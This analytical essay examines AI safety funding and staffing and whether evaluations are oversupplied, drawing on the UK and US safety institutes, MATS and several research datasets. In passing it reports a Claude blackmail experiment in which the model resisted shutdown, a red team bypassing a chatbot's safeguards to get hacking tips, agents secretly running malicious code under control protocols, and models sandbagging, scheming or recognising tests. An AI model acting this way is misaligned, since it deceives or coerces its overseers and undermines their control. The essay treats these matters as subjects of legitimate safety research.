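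AISI has £66 million to spend each financial year. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that the government gave it £240 million in 2025, which would last between three and four years at that rate. The New York Times puts the government's total backing at £360 million. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced another £120 million on 24 October 2026, which would last nearly two more years.

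These sums are a poor guide to the number of evaluators. AISI's published pay bands stop at £145,000, although senior leaders can earn more. If 100 technical staff all earned that much, their pay and pensions would cost about £17 million a year, roughly a quarter of the budget. The rest has to cover other costs, including computing, support staff and grants to outside researchers.

Not all of AISI's technical staff work on evaluations. AISI also studies how to align and control models and how to make society more resilient to AI, and it runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme for mitigation research. Its red-teaming also helps companies improve their safeguards. Counting AISI's whole budget or headcount as evaluations work would therefore overstate how much went into testing.

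In July 2026 Computer Weekly reported that Andy Burnham's new government was disbanding the department AISI belongs to. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models. The extra money in October suggests that ministers want to keep the institute running through the reorganisation.

### The American institute

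The United States government started its own institute at about the same time and has given it much less money. In March 2024, NIST asked Congress for an extra $47.7 million for AI research, testing and standards in fiscal 2025 (NIST, 2024). The request was for the whole agency, so the institute would have received only part of it. The institute got $10 million in fiscal 2025, the same as in the years before and after, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

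The table combines FedScoop's figures with those in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* and NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026).

| Money for CAISI | Amount | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $10 million a year | Received |
| Loan from a federal technology fund | $10 million over two years | Received |
| NIST's request for fiscal 2027 | $17 million more for AI, part of it for CAISI | Before Congress |
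| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million a year | Approved by a House committee |
| Representative Jay Obernolte's preferred level | About $100 million a year | Amendment withdrawn |

Published comparisons of the two institutes differ mainly because of the loan. Transformer counts half of it and puts CAISI's budget this year at about $15 million, which makes AISI's almost six times as large. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, leaves the loan out and puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff, so if AISI has about 100 people, CAISI has around 30.

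CAISI has had trouble keeping staff as well as paying for them. Early in 2025 the Trump administration was dismissing probationary employees, who are typically in their first year or two in a job. The institute was little more than a year old, so it would have had many of them, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* reported that its staff could face cuts. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor resigned within months. By November the centre still had no permanent head, had lost other staff, and had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

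The centre still had some highly regarded researchers, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models. But Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the centre to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty", and said this would take money.

Congress may still provide the money for CAISI. Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment because he could not say exactly how much CAISI would need, and Transformer's sources also say that a procedural rule capped the bill at $20 million. Until the money arrives, the claim that government institutes have absorbed many safety researchers rests far more on Britain than on the United States.

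### Grants and bounties

Philanthropists paid for many of the tests that the new institutes used. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving (and Transformer's main funder), requested proposals for benchmarks that test AI agents. An agent is a system that pursues a complex goal over many steps with little supervision. The call covered useful abilities as well as dangerous ones.

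Governments soon used some of the results. Open Philanthropy lists LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, and METR's own collection of tasks. The British and American institutes used all three when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Researchers could therefore see two governments use their benchmark on unreleased models within about a year, without taking government jobs.

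Open Philanthropy made a second call for proposals in 2025, after deciding that capability evaluations were not good enough for the if-then commitments that relied on them. It wanted harder benchmarks for catastrophic risks, better science on how to run and interpret tests, and ways for outside evaluators to get secure access to models. Universities, non-profits, companies and people who wanted to start an organisation could all apply, though companies faced a higher bar. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks.

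Open Philanthropy expected typical grants of $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years. At Hobbhahn's 2023 prices, a $5 million grant would support between 8 and 25 people for two years, and a $200,000 grant would pay for one or two people for a year. Open Philanthropy announced these figures before choosing any projects, so they don't show how much it spent in total.

Open Philanthropy required each benchmark to test an agent on something directly relevant to a specific catastrophic threat, such as automated AI research, cyberattacks or the ability to undermine human oversight. High scores had to be strong evidence of real danger, which Open Philanthropy expected would require tasks that were difficult for world-class experts and lasted days or more. These requirements ruled out long lists of exam questions, the cheapest kind of evaluation.

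These requirements existed partly because models kept outgrowing the tests. By early 2025 a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten human experts in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score had risen from under 2% at the benchmark's release to 25%. A funder who wants current measurements therefore has to keep paying for new tests, so spending on evaluations can keep rising even if the number of dangers under study stays the same.

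People could also contribute without joining an organisation or winning a large grant. METR ran a bounty programme for tasks designed by outsiders, and AISI published a request for evaluations and agent scaffolding, the software that lets a language model use tools and work through a long task. Both schemes had closed by the time Open Philanthropy issued its second call.

### How MATS changed its mix

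Training programmes such as MATS can steer people towards a subject. In MATS's winter 2023-24 cohort, 52% of the scholars' final presentations featured interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. The organisers decided this was too much and planned to reduce interpretability's share.

MATS chooses its mentors first, and each mentor then selects scholars for their own projects. A cohort's mix of subjects therefore depends heavily on which mentors MATS accepts and how many places it gives them. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, took 10 of the 63 scholars that winter. Rocket and colleagues estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers, so one cohort of about 60 equalled 12% of it, and they worried about unintentionally pushing the field towards one style of research.

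For winter 2025, 87 people applied to be MATS mentors, and MATS set up an independent advisory board to help select among them. The applicants asked for 223 scholars in total, while MATS had money and space for about 80 scholars and 40 mentors. With so many applicants to choose from, MATS reduced interpretability's share and increased the shares of evaluations and "oversight & control", which covers ways to supervise AI systems and limit the harm they can do.

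MATS describes the direction of the change without giving percentages, but the size of the cohorts limits how large it could have been. If interpretability's share had fallen from 52% to 30%, for example, about 18 of the 80 places would have gone to other subjects, split among evaluations, oversight and control. Interpretability's share could also have fallen while its number of scholars stayed the same, because 52% of a cohort of 63 is about 33 people, which is only 41% of a cohort of 80.

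The cohort's papers are also hard to separate by subject. "Ctrl-Z" introduced 257 system administration tasks and tested ways of catching an AI agent that secretly tried to download and run malicious code while doing them. The best method resampled some of the agent's actions and compared them, which cut the rate of successful attacks from 58% to 7% and reduced a harmless agent's performance by 5%. The paper called this a control evaluation, but the work also produced a better safeguard. Another paper, closer to pure mitigation, trained models to admit when a hint had influenced their answer, and undetected cheating fell from 88% of responses to 6%.

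Later cohorts would be hard to classify even with full records. MATS now sorts its research into empirical, theory, technical governance, compute governance, and policy and strategy tracks. Evaluation projects could fall into at least two of these, and the empirical track also includes much of the interpretability and control work.

It is also unclear how many people MATS added to the field rather than moved within it. When Rocket and colleagues asked the 2023-24 scholars what they would otherwise have done that winter, 24% chose independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% chose it with one, while 21% said they would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment. Scholars could pick more than one answer, so these figures overlap, but the programme clearly recruited some newcomers and redirected some people already committed to safety.

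### What attracted people

Money was not the main attraction of government evaluation work, at least for people who could get a job at an AI company. AISI pays technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000, and many of them turned down packages worth millions, according to The New York Times. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic's value has since grown from about $4 billion to a possible $900 billion.

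Even so, the British government had to relax its usual pay rules. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advert from August 2026, offers a top salary of £74,605 in base pay plus a "technical allowance" of £70,395, which nearly doubles the pay.

Newcomers seem to have cared even less about pay. MATS asked its alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average was $2,160 a month, and 35% said they would have come without a stipend. MATS then cut its rate from $40 to $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month, and used the savings to admit about 18 more scholars. The survey left out people the stipend had already put off, and alumni knew by then how useful the programme had been. Still, the result fits Hobbhahn's view that people mainly lacked a stable place to work.

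AISI's advert also offers staff early access to several unreleased models, plenty of computing power, the ability to publish, and a choice of research projects without having to support a product. It lists working with Leung, the prime minister's AI adviser, as another attraction. These are the things AISI thinks will attract applicants, and they may differ from what persuades them. But outside researchers would find some of this hard to get elsewhere, especially early access to models.

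Evaluators can also see the results of their work quickly. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team at 25, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. His team recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The team reports such problems to the companies, which try to fix them. Hobbhahn gave evaluations and interpretability as obvious examples of work that already gets useful feedback from existing models. He thought research on overseeing more advanced AI could also start immediately.

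Free software made it easier to start working on evaluations. AISI built Inspect, an open-source framework for running them. Open Philanthropy encouraged its applicants to use Inspect, and one group of MATS researchers released a test, built with it, of how fully models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. People trained in one part of the field can therefore take their skills and code to another, although critics worry that easy entry also lowers quality.

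Some of the attractions have limits. AISI keeps much of its research private and has no regulatory power. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained, whereas AISI claims privileged access to companies' "development approaches". Both may be true if the companies share selected details. In June 2026 the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, so anyone who joins now gives up a higher salary without getting the public credit that might have made up for it.

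### What job adverts can and cannot show

In 2026, companies hiring for AI safety advertise for engineers to build testing software, red-teamers to attack models before release, and preparedness staff to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Without counts from a fixed set of employers over several years, these adverts are weak evidence that evaluations have taken over safety hiring, because the number of adverts can grow without any researcher changing subject.

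Job titles are one reason it is hard to count the people working on evaluations. A company that once hired a "safety engineer" may now advertise separately for a red-teamer and a misuse specialist. The misuse specialist may spend most of the day on safeguards, which are mitigation rather than evaluation. Other jobs, such as building the data systems used in training or securing a model against theft, could fit either category or neither.

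Staff turnover also affects how many jobs are advertised. Suppose an evaluation team and a mitigation team each have 20 people, and neither is growing. If evaluators stay for two years on average and mitigation researchers for five, the first team will advertise about 10 jobs a year and the second about 4. Government institutes that recruit people for tours of duty would be especially likely to look as if they were expanding. Employers that struggle to fill a post may also advertise it repeatedly.

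A new job in evaluations may not take anyone away from research. AISI's August vacancy is on the team that runs its cyber ranges and tests models before release, so any count of evaluations jobs would include it. But the job is to plan projects, track progress and deal with other parts of government, and applicants do not need to be machine learning researchers.

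## How large a share of AI safety research are evaluations?

Evaluations make up between 2% and 24% of AI safety research, according to three public datasets from 2025 and 2026. The 2% figure counts only papers on dangerous capabilities, while the 24% figure counts papers on every kind of evaluation, including red-teaming. Counting staff instead of papers gives about 17%. No dataset shows how AI companies divide their own safety staff between evaluation and mitigation, and this missing information could change the estimate more than all the other gaps in the data combined.

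### Counting staff

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates how many full-time equivalents (FTEs, a headcount in which two half-time workers count as one) work at AI safety organisations. McAleese found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then made an informed guess at each one's FTEs after looking at its website, staff profiles and published work. He gave each organisation a single category, such as interpretability or evaluations.

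By September 2025 he counted 67 active technical organisations with 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs). He put only three of them in the evaluations category: METR with 31 FTEs, Apollo Research with 19 and AISI with 50. Together these three had 100 FTEs, or 17% of the total, compared with 122 at interpretability organisations.

McAleese gives 2023 as the founding year of all three evaluators. They account for 41% of the 243 FTEs his table lists at organisations founded since the start of that year. This may be why people who watched new organisations appear had the impression that evaluations dominated the field's growth. The comparison leaves out hiring by older organisations. That hiring can't be measured from his data, because his growth curve assumes that each organisation has had its current number of staff since it was founded.

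Assigning each organization a single category is the most serious flaw for estimating the share of evaluators. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability, all 15 of OpenAI's as "LLM safety" and all 30 of Google DeepMind's as miscellaneous. The count therefore includes no evaluators at these companies, although each tests its models before release. All 50 of UK AISI's technical FTEs count as evaluators, even though some work on alignment and control. UK AISI's *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) announced ten papers for that year's conference, including work on making safeguards more robust.

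In the comments, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said that the post actually counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and McAleese agreed. The researcher also put the center's technical staff at about 18 FTEs, compared with McAleese's figure of 10, and noted that many Chinese groups were missing. Another commenter suggested, based on how far McAleese had revised his earlier figures, that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher.

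McAleese also lists some evaluators in the wrong table. CAISI, with 10 FTEs, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with 25, appear only in a separate table of non-technical organisations. A member of the Leverhulme Centre's staff commented that perhaps a quarter of those 25 do relevant work, and that much of it is technical evaluation.

These errors could make the estimate too high or too low. If the field is twice as large and the missing people are all academics who don't work on evaluations, the evaluators' share falls to about 8%. Using AISI's mid-2026 figure of 100 technical staff instead of 50, and counting them all as evaluators, raises the share to 23%, but not all of them are evaluators.

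### Counting conference papers

A 2026 dataset covers every paper accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 up to ICML 2026. Its compilers used a language model to identify AI safety papers from the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers, and to assign each safety paper to one of 17 subjects.

Of the 2,328 safety papers found, 55 (2.4%) were on dangerous-capability evaluations. There were 286 on red-teaming, 457 on alignment training, 199 on safeguards and 657 on interpretability. If mitigation means alignment training, safeguards, monitoring, control and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check), it accounts for 882 papers, or 16 for every paper on dangerous-capability evaluations.

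The dataset has almost no papers on dangerous-capability evaluations in its early years. Their number has grown since, but so has the rest of AI safety research. The conferences accepted 48 safety papers in 2022 and 999 in 2026, even though the 2026 count excludes NeurIPS. If all 55 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations had appeared in 2026, they would make up 5.5% of that year's safety papers. The true share must be lower if any of them appeared earlier.

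The classification is rough. Each paper is assigned only one subject, so an AI model reading the abstract has to choose when a paper both measures a dangerous skill and attacks a model's safeguards. The compilers acknowledge that the boundary of "safety" is fuzzy too. They excluded papers on truthfulness, reliability and fairness, and counted 4.2% of all accepted papers as safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used a broader category, safety and reliability, and placed 1,178 (12%) of 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six universities in it. The two samples differ in other ways, but a broader definition of safety research increases the total and can lower the share of evaluations even if the number of evaluation papers stays the same.

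Conferences also miss a lot of research. The three conferences accepted 744 safety papers in 2025, while *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, one person's history of the field, reports 3,813 safety preprints that year from a keyword search. *I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020* describes a database of close to 4,000 safety papers, built by following citations from about 350 known ones. Neither source gives a share for evaluations that could replace the conference figure.

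### Sorting papers by research agenda

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers work from December 2024 to November 2025, including blog posts and reports as well as papers. The reviewers collected more than 3,000 links, used a language model to filter and sort them, and then reclassified them by hand. They grouped the results into research agendas and estimated the FTEs working on most of them. They call the review shallow because they spent about two hours on each entry.

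The table compares the review's twelve kinds of evaluation with its main mitigation agendas. "Papers" includes blog posts and reports.

| Agenda | Papers | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluations** | | |
| Red-teaming | 57 | 100+ |
| General capability evaluations | 34 | 100+ |
| Other properties, such as honesty | 20 | 20–50 |
| Autonomy | 13 | 10–50 |
| Deception | 13 | 30–80 |
| Awareness of itself or of being tested | 11 | 30–70 |
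| Sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) | 9 | 10–50 |
| Scheming (secretly pursuing unintended goals) | 7 | 30–60 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 6 | 10–50 |
| Progress towards human-level AI | 5 | 10–50 |
| Steganography (hiding messages in ordinary text) | 5 | 1–10 |
| Self-replication | 3 | 10–20 |
| **Mitigation** | | |
| Control (limiting what a misaligned model can do) | 22 | 5–50 |
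| Iterative alignment (adjusting behaviour through training) | 18 | 500+ |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 18 | 10–50 |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | 17 | 10–100 |
| Synthetic training data for alignment | 8 | 50–150 |
| Safeguards that run alongside the model | 6 | 100+ |
| Filtering dangerous material from training data | 4 | 10–50 |

The website for *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 183 papers under evaluations, or 24% of the review's 772 papers, excluding separate lists for individual companies. Without red-teaming, the share is 16%. The reviewers found so much evaluations work that they gave it a top-level section for the first time.

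The paper counts are approximate. The list for general capability evaluations repeats two items and includes a funder's call for grant proposals. Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, appears twice under red-teaming and once under capability evaluations. One paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research is listed under both scheming and red-teaming, although a large part of it concerns training models not to scheme. A commenter from the research company AE Studio found that three titles in the entry about the company's work did not exist, though the links led to real papers. The reviewers say their list is incomplete, but a few dozen errors among 772 items would not change the broad result much.

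The staff estimates are harder to use. The low ends of the twelve ranges for evaluations add up to 361 FTEs, more than half of McAleese's estimate for the entire field, but this sum counts some people several times. The review lists METR under three kinds of evaluation, and Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind under at least three. The review's stated scope also excludes misuse and general capability testing, and therefore much of AISI's work on cyberattacks.

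Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTEs work on iterative alignment "in some sense", mostly on the teams at AI companies that refine a model after its main training. That is nearly as many people as McAleese found in all technical safety work. Many of the people Arb counts probably work on making models more useful as well as better behaved. If all 500 are added to McAleese's total, the 100 evaluators' share falls to about 9%. The share therefore depends as much on whether ordinary training of commercial models counts as safety research as on who counts as an evaluator.

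### Why staff and papers give different answers

McAleese's 17% is about seven times the conference figure of 2.4%, partly because the two categories differ. He counts Apollo Research, which mostly studies what models tend to do, as an evaluator, while the conference category covers only dangerous capabilities. But even with red-teaming included, papers are an awkward measure of how many people test models.

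Evaluators publish much of their work outside conferences, so counts of conference papers leave it out. METR and AISI put test results on their own websites, often within weeks of a model's release. Companies put theirs in system cards, the documents they issue with new models, which can report months of testing by a large team. Arb Research notes that OpenAI's system cards run to about 60 pages and now hold much of the company's public safety work. University researchers, by contrast, build their careers on papers. Only about 600 of the conference safety papers have a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder, so the conference dataset mostly covers different people from McAleese's.

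Some mitigation work also goes unpublished, so a correction for unpublished work has to cover both mitigation and evaluations. The review lists 6 papers for safeguards, an agenda with at least 100 FTEs, and 18 for iterative alignment, which has 500 FTEs. It lists 57 for red-teaming, which has at least 100 FTEs. These lists are selections, so the ratios are rough, but they suggest that an engineer who improves a company's filter is less likely to write a paper about it than someone who breaks one. Published papers may therefore understate mitigation inside companies by more than they understate evaluations.

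Red-teaming causes the other large difference. It counts as evaluation if projects are classified by what they produce, but many of the red-teaming papers in the review introduce a new way of jailbreaking models, which is quite different from testing a particular model to help decide whether to release it. Someone worried that safety researchers spend too much time on pre-release testing should probably leave most of these papers out of the count, but someone worried that researchers document problems without fixing them should include these papers.

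### Narrow and broad shares

The next table shows each share recalculated under a narrow and a broad definition. The definitions match only approximately across datasets, because the datasets use slightly different categories.

| Dataset | Narrow share | Broad share |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese, staff | 12%: METR, Apollo Research and half of AISI | 21%: all of AISI, plus Transluce and three small security organisations |
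| Conference papers | 2.4%: dangerous capabilities | 15%: dangerous capabilities and red-teaming |
| Arb Research, papers | 2.8%: autonomy, weapons and self-replication | 24%: all twelve kinds |

The narrow staff count includes half of AISI. That share is an assumption, because nobody has published how AISI's technical staff divide their time. The broad count includes three security organisations, Palisade Research, Gray Swan AI and Virtue AI, which *A Genealogy of AI Safety* groups with evaluators. Together they have 12 FTEs. Transluce, which McAleese classified as an interpretability organisation, has 15.

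The narrow share is nearly the same in both paper datasets, even though one covers eight years of conferences and the other a single year of papers and blog posts. Both probably miss some tests that appeared only in reports. The review's narrow figure also excludes its 34 general capability papers, which cover dangerous skills along with other things. Including them all would raise the figure to 7%. Dangerous-capability evaluations are a small part of published safety research by any of these figures.

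Under broader definitions, evaluations make up between a seventh and a quarter of AI safety research. These are large shares for work that hardly existed as a separate specialism before 2023, though most published safety research is still about something else. Including the 298 papers on adversarial robustness, the study of how models hold up against inputs designed to fool them, would raise the conference figure to 27%. But those papers cover defences as well as attacks, so many of them are about mitigation.

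### What grants add

Grant records offer a rough check on the other figures. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* attributes $96.7 million, or 13%, of $763.6 million in individual grants to evaluations. Nearly all of the evaluations money dates from 2024 and 2025, and about four-fifths of it came from the American, Canadian, Australian and European authorities that set up testing bodies.

The 13% figure depends on how the author labelled a few very large sums. Canada's $36.5 million all counts as evaluations, but Britain's initial funding for what became AISI counts as "field-building". The dataset attributes about $159 million to AISI in total. Counting all of that as evaluations would raise their share to 33%, which is too high because the $159 million includes the Alignment Project's grants for mitigation research. The dataset is also incomplete. It records only about $1 million for interpretability,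 far too little to pay for the 122 FTEs that McAleese found, even allowing for the companies that pay their own researchers. The 13% figure is better evidence that governments began paying for evaluations in 2024 than it is of evaluations' share of the whole field.

### The split inside AI companies

AI companies may employ more evaluators than METR, Apollo Research and AISI combined, but none of these datasets includes them. Arb Research lists the companies' safety teams but not their sizes. Anthropic has teams for alignment evaluations and red-teaming, alongside others for interpretability, control and safeguards. Google DeepMind has one team that runs evaluations and maintains its safety framework, another for mitigations, and a third that works on both control and alignment evaluations. Even a headcount for each team wouldn't show how much of the third team's work is evaluations.

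The number of people in these teams is also uncertain. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made what she called a rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 people focused on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where McAleese had counted 15 six months earlier. Companies were hiring during those months, but that can't explain a thirteenfold difference. Olson must have counted a much broader range of work as safety, and Mentat complains that what she measured is undefined.

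The share depends heavily on how many of Olson's 373 work on evaluations, which her figure doesn't show. McAleese counts 85 FTEs at the three of those companies that he covers, and replacing them with Olson's 373 gives a field of 892. Evaluations would then make up 11% of the field if none of the 373 work on them, 22% if a quarter do, and 53% if all do. Both extremes are implausible, since every one of these companies does some testing and some mitigation, but the public data don't rule out 15% or 30%.

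Published papers give some idea of what company researchers work on, but not how many people work on it. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches. It found none about controlling untrusted AI systems. A year later, Anthropic had a control team and had published tests of how well monitors catch sabotage by AI agents. The mix of work can change within a year or so, so company papers from 2024 are a poor guide to what company researchers do in 2026.

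Nobody has tracked the evaluators' share of staff over time with a consistent method. McAleese's estimate is for September 2025, before the AI companies agreed to host outside evaluators. The evaluators' share may have risen since then, but mitigation teams have been hiring too, and no published count shows which group grew faster.

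## Why do critics say there are too many evaluators?

There can be too many evaluators even if all of them do useful work. Where the next person should go depends on marginal value, the good that one more researcher or dollar does, rather than on the total value of the work. Evaluations are therefore oversupplied if one more person would do more good in some other kind of safety work. Headcounts alone aren't enough to show this, because even 2% of a field's researchers would be too many if nobody used their results, and half could still be too few.

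Most critics of evaluations object that they are badly made, controlled by AI companies, or harmful. Critics rarely argue that there are too many evaluators, and a person can agree with any of these objections without thinking that evaluators should work on mitigations instead.

### A worked example

The numbers here are hypothetical. Suppose 100 people work on evaluations and 200 on mitigation research, and each kind of work has logarithmic returns, so that every doubling of its staff adds the same amount of value. The total value is then

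V = a ln E + b ln M

where E is the number of evaluators, M is the number of mitigation researchers, and the weights a and b express how much each kind of work matters. One more evaluator adds about a/E, and one more mitigation researcher adds about b/M. With 100 and 200 people, the extra evaluator is worth less only if a/100 is smaller than b/200, which means that a must be less than half of b. Someone who thinks mitigation matters one and a half times as much should therefore still hire an evaluator next. Mitigation already has twice as many people, and they have presumably taken the most valuable projects.

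If mitigation matters three times as much as evaluations, so that a is 1 and b is 3, an extra evaluator adds 0.010 and an extra mitigation researcher adds 0.015. There are then too many evaluators. The best division of the 300 people would be 75 evaluators and 225 mitigation researchers, so 25 evaluators should switch. However, the switch would only do as much good as enlarging both groups by 1.7%, or about five people in all. An oversupply of evaluators can therefore matter little, especially if each of the 25 would need months of retraining.

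The break-even point depends on the headcounts. McAleese counted 100 evaluators among 604 technical staff. If the other 504 all did mitigation research, evaluations would have too many researchers only at a weight below about a fifth of mitigation's. Many of those 504 work on interpretability or theory, so the true break-even point would be higher.

The formula also treats the two kinds of work as independent, which is hard to believe. A safeguard that nobody has tested may not work, and a bad test result is of limited use to a developer with no safeguard to add. A second formula lets each kind of work multiply the value of the other:

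V = E^0.2 × M^0.6

The exponents are still in a ratio of one to three, so the next hire should still be a mitigation researcher. But hiring 100 of them, for a total of 300, increases both V and the value of another evaluator by 28%. At that point, one more person does equal good in either job. Under the first formula, the same 100 hires would not have changed the value of another evaluator. If the two kinds of work do multiply each other's value, hiring more mitigation researchers now strengthens the case for hiring another evaluator later.

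Both calculations assume that evaluations do no harm. Some critics believe that evaluations do more harm than good, in which case their weight would be negative and even one evaluator would be too many. Establishing this takes different evidence.

### Richard Ngo's four criteria

In July 2024 Richard Ngo, then a governance researcher at OpenAI, was concerned, though not confident, that people were building evaluations mainly because they felt they had to do something and evaluations were something they could do. His *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* gave four criteria for a useful evaluation, and he said he often saw proposals that failed all four.

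Ngo wanted evaluators to choose things they can measure rigorously. A laboratory test can establish whether a model solves a certain puzzle, but the model's effect on science or the economy also depends on how people use it. He therefore expected that tests of the model alone would often fail to predict such effects. He also wanted designs simple enough for onlookers to see that the evaluator could not have tuned them to get a preferred result, since every arbitrary choice is another chance to do so.

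Ngo also asked that an evaluation be informative about models of very different ability. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, has a single pass mark, so it is informative only during the short period when models are close to passing. He preferred measures that track improvements over several orders of magnitude. Time horizons are a good example.

His third criterion was that the capability should clearly be worrying. Many people already worry about hacking and deception. Ngo thought automated AI research, by contrast, would alarm only those who already believed AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Daniel Eth disagreed in a reply to the thread. He thought most people dismiss such a catastrophe because it sounds like science fiction, and that it would sound much less so once AI systems were doing AI research.

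Finally, Ngo thought the purpose of a safety evaluation was to create a clear point at which people would act usefully. When evaluators don't know what action a result should trigger, he thought it was often more valuable for them to work that out first, since nobody else may do it. He expected product releases, demonstrations and warning shots (accidents that alert people to a larger danger) to drive action much better than evaluations.

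AISI's simulated attack on a company network meets most of these criteria. It tests an ability that clearly worries people, and its 32 steps distinguish weak models from strong ones. It is reasonably rigorous, although choices such as the token budget greatly affect the score. It is weakest on the last criterion, because AISI did not attach a threshold or a required response to the result.

Ngo also advised evaluators to aim either at learning something or at persuading people, because he thought work that tried to do both would probably do neither. Anthropic's blackmail experiment, in which Claude threatened to expose a fictional executive's affair to avoid being shut down, was openly meant to persuade. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team said the point was to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison 2026). This is a legitimate aim by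 Ngo's standard, but it makes the experiment a poor guide to how often models would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

### Weak evaluations and surplus evaluators

Ngo's last worry was that newcomers can start building an evaluation unusually easily, which can hide how hard it is to build a good one. He expected a few projects to be far more valuable than the rest, because building an evaluation is scientific research. One reader replied that evaluations had always seemed like what people do when they can't make progress on harder problems.

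Ngo wanted evaluators to change how they chose and designed their projects, but he was not calling for fewer evaluators. When a commenter asked whether funders were making bad grants, he answered that he still favoured people working on evaluations and funding talented people to do so.

A field full of weak evaluations can still need evaluators. Suppose, as another hypothetical example, that 5 of 100 evaluation projects are worth 100 units each and the other 95 are worth 1 unit each. The best 5 then produce 84% of the total value. A funder who could identify them in advance could cancel the rest, freeing 95% of the effort and losing only 16% of the value, but otherwise the cuts would remove good projects along with bad ones. A newcomer with a 5% chance of producing one of the best projects would still add about 6 units on average, six times the value of a typical project. Ngo thought that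 most science has this uneven distribution, so mitigation research probably does too, and unevenness alone is no reason to prefer it.

There is plenty of evidence that many evaluations are weak. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) reported that scores on popular benchmarks correlate strongly with model scale, which suggests that most benchmarks measure much the same general ability. If a safety benchmark mainly measures that ability, a company can report progress on safety when it has only trained a larger model.

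Developers can also weaken a sound test by how they use it. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, noticed that Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many saved versions of Claude 4 during training and used the results to guide the training. Anthropic did not state a rule for when to stop, but nostalgebraist inferred that it continued until enough of the tests came out well. Any model released under such a rule passes most of the tests, because passing them is a condition of release. Suppose a badly aligned version has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If a developer tests 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 88%. Results from successive versions of one model are far from independent, so the real figure would be lower, but repeated testing still makes a pass less informative.

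The non-profit Redwood Research argues that alignment assessments are less reliable than companies claim in their system cards and risk reports. Tests of a model's ability to act covertly seem weak to Redwood because models probably recognise the tests, testers may not have drawn out a model's full ability, and a model could be doing badly on purpose. Redwood adds that METR appears to broadly share the companies' confidence, though with more uncertainty.

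David Manheim, head of methodology at AI Evaluation Consensus, makes related complaints in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*. He discusses unclear reporting, developers who train to the test, and benchmarks that have become too easy. He wants to make evaluations reliable enough to base decisions on.

Fixing these faults would take skilled evaluators, so the faults are not yet a reason to have fewer evaluators. They would become a reason if they could not be fixed. For instance, if capable models always recognised staged behavioural tests and behaved well in them, another person building such tests would add almost nothing, however skilled they were. Most capability evaluations would be unaffected, except where models deliberately do badly.

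Ngo has since become more doubtful. In a later exchange about interpretability, he wrote that interpretability and theoretical work on the nature of agents were almost the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. He could not tell whether evaluations were good, bad or neutral overall, and he felt the same about almost all governance work and about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training models to behave as people want. He complained that large parts of the field had stopped trying to make models more aligned and were doing work whose benefits would be mainly political. That comes close to saying that evaluations are oversupplied. But he wanted more fundamental science, whereas much mitigation research is engineering, and he doubted that engineering reliably helps either. His opponent replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes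 from engineering.

### The argument that evaluations do harm

An adviser to ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, went much further in a forum post in early 2026. The adviser argued that the evaluations work of METR, Apollo Research and AISI is harmful (a negative weight in the formula above), and that it should get no further attention or investment and perhaps stop.

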